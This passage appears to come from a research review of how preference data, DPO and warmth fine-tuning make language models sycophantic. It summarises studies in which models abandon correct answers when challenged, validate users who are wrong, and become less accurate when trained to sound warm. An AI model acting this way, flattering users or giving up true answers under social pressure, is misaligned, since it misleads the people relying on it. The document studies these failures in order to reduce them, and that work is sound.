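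| Dataset | Preferred reply agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred reply agreed less | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. The running example, in which 70% of annotators choose the kind reply, is therefore more pessimistic than general preference data suggest, though few pairs in these datasets involved a choice between honesty and kindness.

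A preference for agreement is only a problem when the user is wrong. The margins vary with the kind of claim:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

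HH-RLHF and Community Alignment fit the optimistic prediction fairly well. HH-RLHF's crowd-workers favoured agreement much less when the user's moral claim was invalid, and Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the reply that agreed less. Chatbot Arena's voters, by contrast, favoured agreement most strongly on moral claims that were wrong, perhaps because many of them were judging replies to their own views.

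The effect of the stakes is similarly mixed. If annotators cared more about truth when a mistake could do serious harm, the margin would shrink as the stakes rise. In HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 points at low stakes to 2.9 at high stakes. In Chatbot Arena it rose from 7.8 to 16.3, and in Community Alignment it stayed close to zero. A reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes could therefore learn to adjust to the situation and still become more agreeable when agreement is most dangerous.

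Chatbot Arena's voters sensibly tended to reward correction when they had made an invalid claim but seemed open to criticism, with a margin for agreement of −3.5. When their claim was valid, the margin was +21.8 if they seemed defensive or in search of validation and +13.4 if they seemed open to criticism. In the other two datasets, people slightly favoured agreement even when the user was wrong and open to criticism.

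Bhattacharjee and colleagues also counted replies that failed to challenge a claim when they should have. In Chatbot Arena, only the preferred reply had this fault in 10.9% of pairs, and only the other reply had it in 8.8%. The difference was 2.0 percentage points there, 2.3 in HH-RLHF and 0.1 in Community Alignment. These differences are small, but optimisation can enlarge a small preference for unwarranted agreement.

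The opposite mistake is strongly challenging a user who is right. In Chatbot Arena, the preferred reply alone did this in 2.2% of pairs, and the rejected reply alone did it in 6.3%. The difference was in the same direction in the other two datasets. This may be part of why general preference data doesn't seem to produce reward models that favor needless disagreement.

The averages are more reliable than the breakdowns. In a validation test, the grader matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 replies. But when the researchers repeated the audit with two other AI graders, any two graders gave the same verdict on which reply in a pair was more agreeable, or whether they tied, only 54 to 61% of the time. All three graders still found a positive margin in every dataset. If their errors were random, those errors would have shrunk the margins, so the true preference for agreement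 could be somewhat stronger than measured.

The margins also don't isolate the effect of agreement. The two replies in a Chatbot Arena pair usually come from different models, and the more agreeable one may also be longer, clearer or warmer. Voters may have preferred it for any of these reasons.

### Warranted agreement can teach the wrong lesson

A reward model can become sycophantic even if annotators reward agreement only when it is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a dataset with many valid claims may teach a model to associate agreement with reward more broadly.

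The two-weight model shows how this could happen. Suppose all replies are equally warm, so only the weights on truth (a) and agreement (c) matter. The agreeing reply then leads by c + a when the user is right, because it is also true, and by c − a when the user is wrong, because it is false. The second lead is negative if a is greater than c.

Suppose annotators choose the true reply 73% of the time, whether or not the user is right. Let c be the reward model's weight on agreement and a its weight on truth. If the data includes both kinds of user, the best fit has c + a = 1 and c − a = −1, so a = 1 and c = 0, and the model rewards truth and ignores agreement. If every user in the data is right, however, the labels determine only that c + a = 1. Starting from zero, with agreement three times as easy to detect as truth, training ends with c = 0.9 and a = 0.1. When the next user is wrong, the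 model predicts that the agreeing reply will be chosen 69% of the time, although annotators would choose it only 27% of the time.

Adding some examples with mistaken users would eventually correct the reward model's preference for agreement. But reward models usually train for only one or two passes over the data, so some of that preference may remain if such examples are rare.

Honest-or-kind pairs could help by supplying examples of mistaken or overhopeful users, which general data may lack. If annotators mostly choose the honest reply, and general data shows that a warm tone is welcome, training on both could teach a reward model to score truthful replies higher without favouring cold ones. Training on both would reinforce the preference for agreement, however, if annotators mostly choose the kind reply.

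Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not test this by training a model on the three datasets. They did train a small model, but only in a separate experiment about the instructions given to AI judges. Their audit therefore shows what people chose, but not what a reward model would learn from those choices.

### Sycophancy before preference training

Language models usually go through pretraining on a large body of text, then supervised fine-tuning, then preference training. If a model is already sycophantic before preference training, annotators' choices can't be the only source of its sycophancy.

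Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this on SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three small models whose developers released a copy after each training stage. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 had preference training with DPO, and SmolLM3 had it with a related method. The first test measured how often a model abandoned a right answer to a maths or medical question after a rebuttal. In the second, a user described their background and opinions and then asked for the model's view, so 50% agreement would be neutral. The third was ELEPHANT, which measures excessive validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing.

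| Test | Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up right answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Agreeing with opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
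| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

In all nine comparisons, the score after supervised fine-tuning was at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 points. It lowered the score in four others and left one unchanged, so the average change across all nine was close to zero.

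The 92% figure somewhat understates the effect of preference training because every score is measured from zero. On the opinion test, the natural baseline is 50%, the neutral score. Measured from that baseline, DPO produced about a sixth of Tülu 3's final tilt towards users' opinions.

Some changes on ELEPHANT were also larger than the averages suggest. On Reddit posts whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, DPO raised the share of OLMo 3's replies that validated the poster's feelings from 74% to 88%, and the share that were indirect from 66% to 84%. But the share that accepted the poster's framing fell from 88% to 71%. The table's average includes only the first of these three changes. DPO seems to have softened OLMo 3's wording while making it more likely to question the user's assumptions, which is closer to telling the truth kindly than to comforting the user with a falsehood.

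That pattern did not hold for the other models. On the same posts, DPO made Tülu 3 more indirect but barely changed how often it accepted the framing. Preference training changed SmolLM3 little on either measure. When the researchers asked for a one-word verdict on who was at fault, however, SmolLM3 wrongly cleared the poster 82% of the time before preference training and 54% afterwards. (Part of the drop came from answers that contained no verdict.)

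Yang and colleagues then searched the training data for the source of the sycophancy. For each model, they found a direction in its internal activations that separated answers agreeing with a user's opinion from answers disagreeing with it. They then measured how far examples from each training stage pointed in that direction. Fine-tuning and preference data scored about equally per example, but the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model were also fine-tuning datasets.

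This direction probably does not measure sycophancy in ordinary text. Tülu 3's highest-scoring dataset consists of maths problems, such as working out how much Mr Johnson will spend taking his three children to the pool. SmolLM3's contains summaries of messages in which people are pleased with each other's progress. The researchers note that high-scoring examples tend to contain cheerful words and named people. Steering SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 along the direction did make them more sycophantic on 20 test prompts, but a direction can influence sycophancy and still respond to many other things.

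Counting examples also leaves out the difference between the two replies in each preference pair. For all three models, the chosen replies scored about 0.02 higher than the rejected ones. That is not negligible compared with the average fine-tuning example, which scored between 0.01 and 0.05 above the average of all the training data.

Another problem is that models already trained on preferences wrote a sizable portion of the fine-tuning data. Some of the sycophancy that appeared before the preference stage may have come from annotators' choices in training those earlier models. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence, because the earlier models' developers haven't published their training data.

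This is evidence against blaming a policy's sycophancy entirely on its own preference data, but it does not show that honest-or-kind pairs would be harmless. The preference data in these pipelines rewards many qualities at once, and a dataset built around one conflict could have a much stronger effect in a single direction.

### Pairs that look harmless

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, reached a less reassuring conclusion about OLMo 3, one of the same models. They took 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in their study answered correctly, then challenged each answer with remarks such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." OLMo 3 switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after DPO.

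The preference data contained no obvious cause. Only 4% of the roughly 260,000 pairs came from conversations with more than one turn. Among those, the researchers found 11 in which the user corrected a fact, and none rewarded the model for giving in. An AI judge then checked every pair for agreement with the user. When exactly one reply endorsed the user's belief, that reply was chosen 87.3% of the time if the belief was true and 10.6% of the time if it was false.

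These labels reward agreement when the user is right and correction when the user is wrong, as the optimistic prediction requires. The policy trained on them still became much quicker to abandon correct answers.

Blank and colleagues trace the change to the models that wrote the replies. In about half of the pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the chosen reply and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected one. Nobody compared the two replies, because the developers assumed the larger model's would be better. Under the same 11 challenges, the large model abandoned a correct answer 13.6% of the time and the tiny one did so 0.6% of the time.

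DPO can pass on this difference without an example of it. If one model always writes the chosen replies and another always writes the rejected ones, the score that best explains the labels is

score of a reply = log (probability that the first model writes it / probability that the second model writes it)

A policy trained to increase this score becomes more like the large model and less like the tiny one, including in conversations the pairs never cover. The large model is about 22 times as likely as the tiny one to back down when challenged, so backing down gets a high score.

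To test this explanation, the researchers trained 15 policies with DPO on the same prompts, using different pairs of models to write the replies. The logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates of backing down accounted for 76% of the variation in the policies' rates. More than a third of answers flipped with the original pair of models, but only 0.6% flipped when the researchers reversed the labels so that the tiny model's replies became the chosen ones.

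The reversed labels also reduced the model's accuracy on the full set of questions to 39%, compared with 58% under the original labels, and about a fifth of its answers contained no recognisable choice. The model did not learn to keep its answers under every kind of challenge. When the challenge named a wrong answer, the model still accepted it 82% of the time. The tiny Qwen model has a similar weakness. It hardly ever changed its answer when the challenge named no alternative, but it accepted a named wrong answer 59% of the time.

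A comparison using replies from two other models, both OLMo 2, makes it less likely that quality alone explains the effect. The larger model backs down less often than the smaller one (27% against 46%). Choosing the larger model's replies left the new policy's rate of backing down at 12%, about where it started, while choosing the smaller model's replies raised it to 18%.

Six other methods that train on chosen and rejected replies raised the flip rate at least as much as DPO did. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen replies alone raised it to 21%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. The rejected replies therefore also contribute to the increase, as they would when annotators choose between honest and kind replies.

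### Why filtering the pairs failed

Blank and colleagues tested whether developers could fix the problem by finding and deleting a few bad examples. They measured how closely the difference between the two replies in each pair matched the change that DPO made to the model's internal activations. They then removed up to 60,000 of the pairs with the closest match, and the flip rate did not fall. In earlier work, removing 30,000 pairs with the same method had eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behaviour.

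To find the most influential pairs, they also estimated how much each one would push a model towards giving in to social pressure. They then trained policies on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs from the half written by the two Qwen models. These policies flipped at most three percentage points more often than policies trained on 25,000 random pairs. The method worked better on an older preference dataset with more varied sources.

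The amount of data mattered more than which pairs it contained. Policies trained on random samples from the Qwen half flipped 14% of answers after 10,000 pairs, 27% after 50,000 and 33% after 100,000. Each pair seems to contribute a little, so there is no small group of pairs to remove that would prevent the flips.

This is only limited evidence that a modest batch of honest-or-kind pairs would do little harm. Ten thousand of the OLMo 3 pairs added less than two percentage points, but very few of those pairs concerned agreement. In an honest-or-kind pair, agreement is one of the main differences between the two replies, so a model could learn about it from far fewer examples.

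### How far the two studies conflict

Both studies measured how often OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 gave up correct answers before and after DPO. One plays down the effect of DPO, while the other found that it more than doubled the rate. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the simulated user said.

Yang and colleagues always name a wrong answer in their rebuttals, as in "The answer should be 42." In their main test, Blank and colleagues tell the model only that it is or may be wrong. They also run six challenges that name a wrong option, which allow a closer comparison.

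| How the user pushes back | OLMo 3 before DPO | OLMo 3 after DPO | Tülu 3 before DPO | Tülu 3 after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names a wrong answer (Yang and colleagues) | 60.5% | 63.8% | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Names a wrong answer (Blank and colleagues) | 97.5% | 96.7% | 71.4% | 61.2% |
| Names no answer (Blank and colleagues) | 12.5% | 31.6% | 11.4% | 7.0% |

When the user names a wrong answer, the two studies broadly agree that DPO changes OLMo 3 little and makes Tülu 3 firmer. Tülu 3 also becomes firmer when the user names no answer. The large increase appears only in OLMo 3, when the user says it was wrong without naming another answer. Yang and colleagues did not test that case, so their results don't contradict this finding.

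The agreement on OLMo 3 is weaker than it looks. Before DPO, the model already accepted 97.5% of the wrong options that Blank and colleagues' users named, so the rate could hardly have risen. Yang and colleagues' test left more room for an increase, but its average combines opposite changes in maths and medicine. After DPO, OLMo 3 gave up 53.5% of its correct maths answers, up from 46.9%, and 82.2% of its correct medical answers, down from 86.7%.

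The tests also differ in how they pressure the model. Half of Yang and colleagues' rebuttals come with an invented explanation or citation, so a model that gives in may be responding to what looks like evidence. Half also put the wrong answer before a fresh copy of the question, instead of challenging an answer the model has just given. Blank and colleagues offer no evidence beyond vague appeals to experts, research or textbooks, but they require a one-letter reply, so the model cannot explain why it is keeping its answer.

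Preference training need not make a model more sycophantic, but a poor choice of replies can make it much more so, as results from Tülu 3 show. Its original pairs came from a varied pool of models, with an AI judge picking the better replies, and DPO on them lowered the flip rate under bare challenges from 11% to 7%. When Blank and colleagues kept Tülu 3's prompts but had the large and tiny Qwen models write the replies, DPO raised the rate to 27%.

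Neither study trained a separate reward model or tested pairs in which kindness and truth conflict. But Blank and colleagues' result suggests a further risk in building such pairs. If one model writes all the kind replies, another writes all the honest ones, and annotators usually prefer the kind ones, a policy trained with DPO may also pick up other habits of the model that wrote the kind replies, such as how quickly it backs down when a user disputes its arithmetic. This effect would be weaker if annotators split 70 to 30 than if they always favoured one writer, but checking the pairs for flattery would not reveal it.

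## Does rewarding warmth bring falsehood with it?

A reward model that has learned to reward only a warm tone doesn't score falsehoods higher, but a policy trained on its scores could still become less truthful. If the policy can become warmer without becoming less accurate, it will add sympathy to what it would have said anyway, which is a nuisance at worst. Otherwise, rewarding tone will produce false reassurance even when no training pair contains a lie.

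Rewarding warmth could increase falsehood through selection if a policy's warm drafts are already false more often than its cold ones. This happened with the novelist's drafts, where every harsh draft was true, so rewarding warmth raised the share of falsehoods. If warm and harsh drafts had been false equally often, the same reward would have left that share unchanged. Developers can check for this before training by comparing how often a policy's warm and cold drafts are false.

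Training can also have side effects that selection can't. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia's formula only rescales the probabilities of replies, but real training adjusts weights that the model uses for every reply. Learning to write "I know how hard you've worked on this" might make the model more likely to tell people what they hope to hear. Most evidence on such spillover comes from supervised fine-tuning.

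### Five models trained to sound warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) ran the largest experiment, reported in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, the journal version of the 2025 preprint on warm fine-tuning. They took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies, instructing it to make them warmer but keep the exact meaning and factual content. They fine-tuned five models on the rewrites: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. They tested the models with questions about trivia, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories.

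The warm models made more errors than the originals on all four sets of questions, by an average of 7.43 percentage points. The originals' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and the average relative increase was about 60%. In an example from the researchers' own institute, a warm model asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack might reply that "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief" (Oxford Internet Institute, 2026).

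The researchers also added sentences to the questions, giving the user a mood, a relationship with the model, something at stake or a false belief about the answer.

| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| High or low stakes | 7.4 |
| A relationship with the model | 6.6 |
| An emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness in particular | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
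| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Warmth training seems to have made the models less accurate in general, as well as more sycophantic. In the analysis that produced the 12.1-point gap, the gap was already 6.8 points when the user expressed neither a belief nor an emotion. A learned tendency to agree would not explain those 6.8 points, because plain questions give the models nothing to agree with.

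Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on maths problems and a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their replies were shorter, but a gap of 6.99 points remained after adjusting for length.

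The researchers also fine-tuned the three largest models on cold versions of the same conversations, rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below. They were consistently lower than the warm models' rates, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of comparisons. So fine-tuning on these conversations doesn't necessarily make a large model less accurate.

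A cold rewrite isn't a neutral control, though. Making a reply concise may help a model answer factual questions, which could hide some damage from the fine-tuning. The researchers also used a lower learning rate for the cold version of GPT-4o because its training was less stable, so it may have changed less than the warm version.

We also can't be sure that the warm rewrites kept the same content, because the researchers compared only a random sample of 50 with the originals. If GPT-4o sometimes softened a claim while making it friendlier, the models may have learned some of their inaccuracy directly from the training examples.

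Another test avoids this problem because it involved no fine-tuning. The researchers instead used a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to tell the three largest models to be warm. Accuracy still fell in some cases, by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b when users stated a false belief. These losses were smaller and less consistent than those from fine-tuning, but the fine-tuning data could not have caused them.

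### A control with no change of tone

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (October 2026), Shi, Mehreen and colleagues objected that the original study never fine-tuned a model on the same conversations with unaltered replies. They assembled 15,870 conversations from the same public collection and used them to fine-tune three models of about 8 billion parameters each. They trained one version of each model on the original replies, another on warm rewrites, and a third on rewrites whose tone matched the topic, such as direct for facts, firm for users' mistakes and warm for personal troubles.

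The table shows how much the first two versions' test scores changed from the starting model's, in percentage points. A negative number means a worse score. MASK measures honesty under pressure.

| Test | Llama, original replies | Llama, warm | Qwen, original replies | Qwen, warm | DeepSeek, original replies | DeepSeek, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | −2 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −14 | −5 |
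| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | −9 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −2 |
| MedQA (medicine) | −2 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −10 | −9 |
| MASK (honesty) | −16 | −8 | +32 | +34 | −26 | −11 |

Across the three accuracy tests, models trained on the original replies lost an average of 6.3 points, compared with 5.9 for those trained on warm replies and 5.8 for those trained on replies whose tone matched the topic. Comparing the warm models only with their starting points would have made warmth appear to cause a loss that also occurred without it.

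This is a serious objection to attributing every loss after warm fine-tuning to warmth, but it doesn't show how much of the loss in the earlier study came from the data. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations and, for the models with downloadable weights, twice the learning rate, though they made one pass through the data instead of two. Their training seems to have been more disruptive. After training on the original replies, Llama lost 14 points on maths problems and DeepSeek lost 27, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models kept their maths scores. When fine-tuning does that much general damage, a smaller effect of tone is hard to detect.

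The tests also differed. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of the questions about misconceptions and medicine, while Ibrahim and colleagues let models answer in their own words. Multiple-choice tests may miss the problem, since warm models in the earlier study also did well on one. A model can pick the right option from a list and still soften the answer when writing to a worried user.

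The two controls tested models of different sizes: the cold control used models with at least 32 billion parameters, and the unchanged-tone control used only small ones. Llama-3.1-8B, the only model in both studies, was also the only one in the earlier study to lose general knowledge after warm fine-tuning, but Ibrahim and colleagues did not train a cold version of it. Small models may lose accuracy from almost any fine-tuning of this kind, while larger ones lose it mainly from warm fine-tuning.

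The new control is also flawed because the warm replies had been through a rewriter and the control replies had not. As in the double-rewriting experiments on reward models, a rewriter can improve a reply in ways unrelated to tone, and those improvements could offset any harm from the warmth. A neutral rewrite of every reply would make the comparison fairer.

### Mixed scores for honesty and sycophancy

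The MASK scores show no simple effect of either warmth or fine-tuning on honesty. Qwen's honesty rose from 31% to 63% after it learned from the original replies, and rose about as much with the other two versions. In the other two models, honesty fell more after training on the original replies than on the warm ones.

MASK checks whether a model's reply contradicts beliefs it expresses elsewhere, which has little to do with comforting anyone. One prompt, for example, asks for a persuasive article proving that the 1969 moon landing was a hoax. The scores also come from only 125 questions, so the eight-point difference between Llama's two versions could easily be due to chance.

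The sycophancy test could detect little harm from warmth, because the models almost always agreed with the user before fine-tuning. Each question describes a user with a stated opinion, then asks the model to choose an answer. Before fine-tuning, Llama chose an answer that differed from the user's view 3.7% of the time, Qwen 6.4% and DeepSeek 4.3%. After warm fine-tuning, the rates were 3.6%, 4.4% and 3.0%, close to those of the versions trained on original replies. The test also uses philosophical, political and research opinions, so it doesn't test the condition in which a user states a factual mistake.

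Shi and colleagues also made a smaller dataset of 4,803 examples closer to the tests. Training on it caused much less general damage, but uniform warmth did appear to reduce honesty. With uniform warmth, MASK scores fell from 50% to 27% for Llama, from 31% to 22% for Qwen and from 68% to 55% for DeepSeek. With tone matched to the task, the scores were 42%, 51% and 62%. Llama also became somewhat less sycophantic with matched tone, differing from the user 9.6% of the time, while uniform warmth left the rate at 3.7%.

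The warm versions did at least as well as the tone-matched ones on misconceptions and medicine. They seem to have kept their knowledge while becoming more likely to write things that contradict it. This is closer to the original worry about warmth than the paper's title suggests.

Even so, this comparison can't isolate the effect of tone. It had no neutral version, and GPT-4o wrote the training replies from scratch instead of rewriting existing ones. When told to sound like the user's closest friend, GPT-4o may have agreed with some users who were wrong. The tone-matched data included firm replies for the examples designed to reduce sycophancy. The models may therefore have reproduced a difference in the content of their training replies.

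Prompting experiments also test this without fine-tuning. A prompt asking for warmth throughout lowered Llama's score on misconceptions from 74% to 58% and its medical score from 55% to 43%, although its maths improved. Compared with a minimal prompt, a different prompt that put accuracy first and asked for warmth where appropriate raised Llama's empathy rating from 3.47 to 3.79 out of 5, its score on misconceptions from 74% to 80% and its MASK score from 50% to 85%. GPT-4o-mini also improved on all three. Warmth and honesty can therefore increase together, at least when the instructions ask for both.

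The researchers found weaker evidence than Ibrahim and colleagues did that warm models make more errors when users express emotion. Adding an emotional sentence to trivia questions lowered the original Llama's accuracy by 4 points and the warm version's by 5. The original DeepSeek lost 4 points and the warm version lost 1. These tests didn't combine an emotion with a false belief, which produced the widest gap between warm and original models in the earlier study.

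### A reward for empathy

The experiment closest to training a policy with a reward for warmth is in an appendix to the same paper. Qwen2.5-7B wrote eight replies to each message from a user describing a personal experience. An AI judge scored how well each reply understood the user's feelings, expressed care and met the user's unspoken needs. A smaller part of the reward covered qualities such as clarity, objectivity and accuracy, but the judge had no reference answers to check the replies against.

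Over 500 steps of reinforcement learning, the policy's empathy rating rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. Its scores on maths and misconceptions were unchanged, and its medical score rose slightly. But its trivia score fell from 35% to 29%, its MASK score from 26% to 20%, and the rate at which it differed from users' opinions from 3.6% to 3.1%.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy on replies it wrote itself, so it doesn't have to imitate unfamiliar text. If imitating such text causes most of the damage in supervised fine-tuning, rewarding warmth should do less harm. The steady maths and medical scores fit this, but the losses in trivia and honesty suggest that rewarding empathy may itself do some harm.

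One training run of one model is limited evidence for that conclusion. The drop in the MASK score amounts to seven or eight questions, and the trivia test is scored by exact match, so phrasing a correct answer in a friendlier way could lower the score. There was also no comparison run that rewarded something other than empathy.

### Why warmth and agreement might go together

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may learn the connection between warmth and falsehood from human conversation, where people often soften or withhold unwelcome truths to seem kind. They also suggest that annotators may reward warmth over correctness, so that preference training creates or strengthens the connection.

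Research on role-play gives some support to the first explanation. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) gave 13 small models 275 characters to play, ranging from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. Each model rated the characters' agreeableness on a personality questionnaire. It then responded in character to 4,950 prompts in which a user gave an opinion and asked for agreement.

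In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable characters agreed with users more often. The correlation reached 0.87 in Llama-3.1-8B, but it was −0.48 in GPT-OSS-20B, the largest model. Part of the connection comes from how agreeableness was defined, since a preference for avoiding conflict counts as a form of agreeableness in the questionnaire. The prompts were also about opinions, so characters who agreed with users weren't necessarily saying anything false.

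Playing a character usually made a model less sycophantic than it was without one. Llama-3.1-8B agreed with users 36% of the time by default but only 5% on average in character, and its agreement rate was well below the default for 99% of the characters. An agreeable character may therefore agree more than a disagreeable one but still less than an ordinary assistant. The models received instructions but no new training, so the study shows what they already associate with agreeable people rather than what a reward for warmth would teach them.

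*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* also looked for the connection in models' internal activations, and found that the direction for praising users was nearly unrelated to the directions for agreeing with them. The directions for agreeing with users who were right and users who were wrong were almost identical in early layers but separated later. Strengthening the praise direction made a model flatter users more, with little effect on whether it accepted their mistakes. This suggests that a policy could learn to say "You should be so proud of this" without learning to say the chapter is ready. But the experiments used sums, simple facts and obvious compliments, and a reward could still change both behaviours at once.

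Other experiments found that sycophancy was harder to separate from agreement with true claims. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a direction meant to reduce sycophancy also reduced agreement with true claims, by 30% with neutral prompts and 3% with casual ones. Sycophantic agreement occurred 93% of the time with casual framing and 5% with neutral framing, so an informal style may be enough to cause it.

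Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* that strengthening Claude Sonnet 4.5's representations of positive emotions such as "loving" made it more sycophantic, while suppressing them made it harsher. A general disposition to be affectionate may be harder to separate from agreement than formulaic praise is.

Current models show a similar difficulty when developers push them towards accuracy instead of warmth. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in multi-turn conversations. With ordinary instructions they were often sycophantic but rarely cold. Telling them to prioritise accuracy reduced sycophancy, but made seven of the eight significantly more likely to withhold emotional validation that the user deserved. In a smaller test of four assistants, two still became more likely to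 withhold it when the prompt explicitly allowed warmth.

Anthropic described a related trade-off in December 2025. It had its models continue conversations in which older versions of Claude may have been sycophantic. Haiku 4.5 corrected course appropriately 37% of the time and Opus 4.5 only 10%. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, which users could find excessive, and had reduced that tendency in Opus. Yet in new conversations Opus 4.5 was far less sycophantic than its predecessor, Opus 4.1, so making it less combative didn't make it sycophantic everywhere.

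### From imitating replies to scoring them

Apart from the one reinforcement learning run, the training experiments here teach policies to imitate examples. They don't fit reward models to pairs of replies, so the 7.43-point rise in errors doesn't measure how honest-or-kind data would affect a reward model. Reward models score answers instead of writing them, and none of these studies tested whether learning to score warmth highly would also make a reward model score falsehoods higher. It might, because developers build reward models from language models that may already associate warmth with agreement.

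The findings about policies apply more directly. Even if a reward model learns only to reward warmth, the policy it trains may still become less accurate, as the fine-tuned and prompted models sometimes did. Supervised fine-tuning on warm replies does not penalise the model for errors it later makes, but a reward model can, if its scores also depend on whether replies are true.

Rewarding truth as well as warmth can prevent this rise in falsehoods, even if truth has the smaller weight. With the novelist's drafts, rewarding only warmth raised the share of falsehoods from 30% to 42% at an optimisation pressure of k = 2. Adding a reward of 0.5 for true replies lowers the share to 21%. This calculation covers only selection among the replies the policy already writes. Spillover could add errors, but the reward model would score those lower too, whereas a reward for warmth alone would not penalise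 them.

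## Choosing which replies to compare

Comparing replies that differ only in truth, or only in kindness, can establish whether a reward model has learned to reward truth. Honest-or-kind pairs can't, because their replies differ in both. A dataset has a crossed design if truth and kindness vary independently, so that all four combinations appear.

### Six pairs from four replies

The four replies to the novelist make six pairs. The rates below are invented. Each is the share of annotators who choose the reply named first.

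| Pair | What the choice measures | Rate if truth and kindness simply add up | Rate if they interact |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-kind or false-kind | Truth, when both are kind | 80% | 80% |
| True-kind or true-harsh | Kindness, when both are true | 90% | 90% |
| True-harsh or false-kind | Truth minus kindness | 31% | 31% |
| True-harsh or false-harsh | Truth, when both are harsh | 80% | 60% |
| False-kind or false-harsh | Kindness, when both are false | 90% | 77% |
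| True-kind or false-harsh | Truth and kindness together | 97% | 93% |

Annotators favour the true reply by 4 to 1 when both replies are kind, and the kind reply by 9 to 1 when both are true. The weights are the logarithms of these odds, 1.39 for truth and 2.20 for kindness, so these annotators value both but would usually give up truth to get kindness. For the original honest-or-kind pair, the Bradley–Terry model then predicts that 31% choose the harsh truth, which is odds of 4 to 9.

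On its own, that 31% could equally have come from annotators who prefer falsehood or who notice only warmth. Together with the other two rates, it measures how annotators weigh truth against kindness when they can't have both. If half of them chose the harsh truth instead, no single set of scores could reproduce all three rates. The developers would then know that something else was affecting the choices, such as rudeness discouraging annotators from reading the chapter.

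In the last column, truth counts for more when the reply is kind. The first three rows are the same as before, so this interaction shows up only in pairs that include the false, harsh reply, no matter how many comparisons are made among the three more natural replies. About 80 labels on each of the two truth comparisons would usually be enough to tell 80% from 60%, far fewer than the 2,600 needed to separate rules by small differences in warmth.

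Training on crossed pairs can also correct a leaning that the model inherited. Honest-or-kind pairs never change the sum of the weights on truth and warmth, but a pair of equally warm replies changes only the weight on truth.

### Cases where the user is right

Comparing two equally kind replies doesn't fully isolate the effect of truth, because the false reply also gives the novelist the answer they hoped for. The 1.39 is therefore the weight on truth minus the weight on agreement.

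To separate the weights on truth and agreement, developers need a chapter that is ready to send. The true, kind reply is then "yes", and the false, kind reply gently tells the writer to revise. Suppose 95% of annotators choose the true "yes" (another invented figure). The odds are 19 to 1, so the log-odds are 2.94, which is the sum of the two weights. The weight on truth is the average of 1.39 and 2.94, or 2.17, and the weight on agreement is half their difference, or 0.78. A dataset with only weak chapters would have understated how much annotators value truth and hidden their preference for agreement.

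Training data that leaves out one kind of user can teach a model the wrong lesson. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Gemma model on arithmetic problems in which the user always proposed the right answer and the assistant praised and confirmed it. The model learned to confirm wrong answers too. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes the same effect with similar training data. Honest-or-kind pairs in which the honest reply is usually preferred have the opposite gap, because they leave out users whose hopes are correct.

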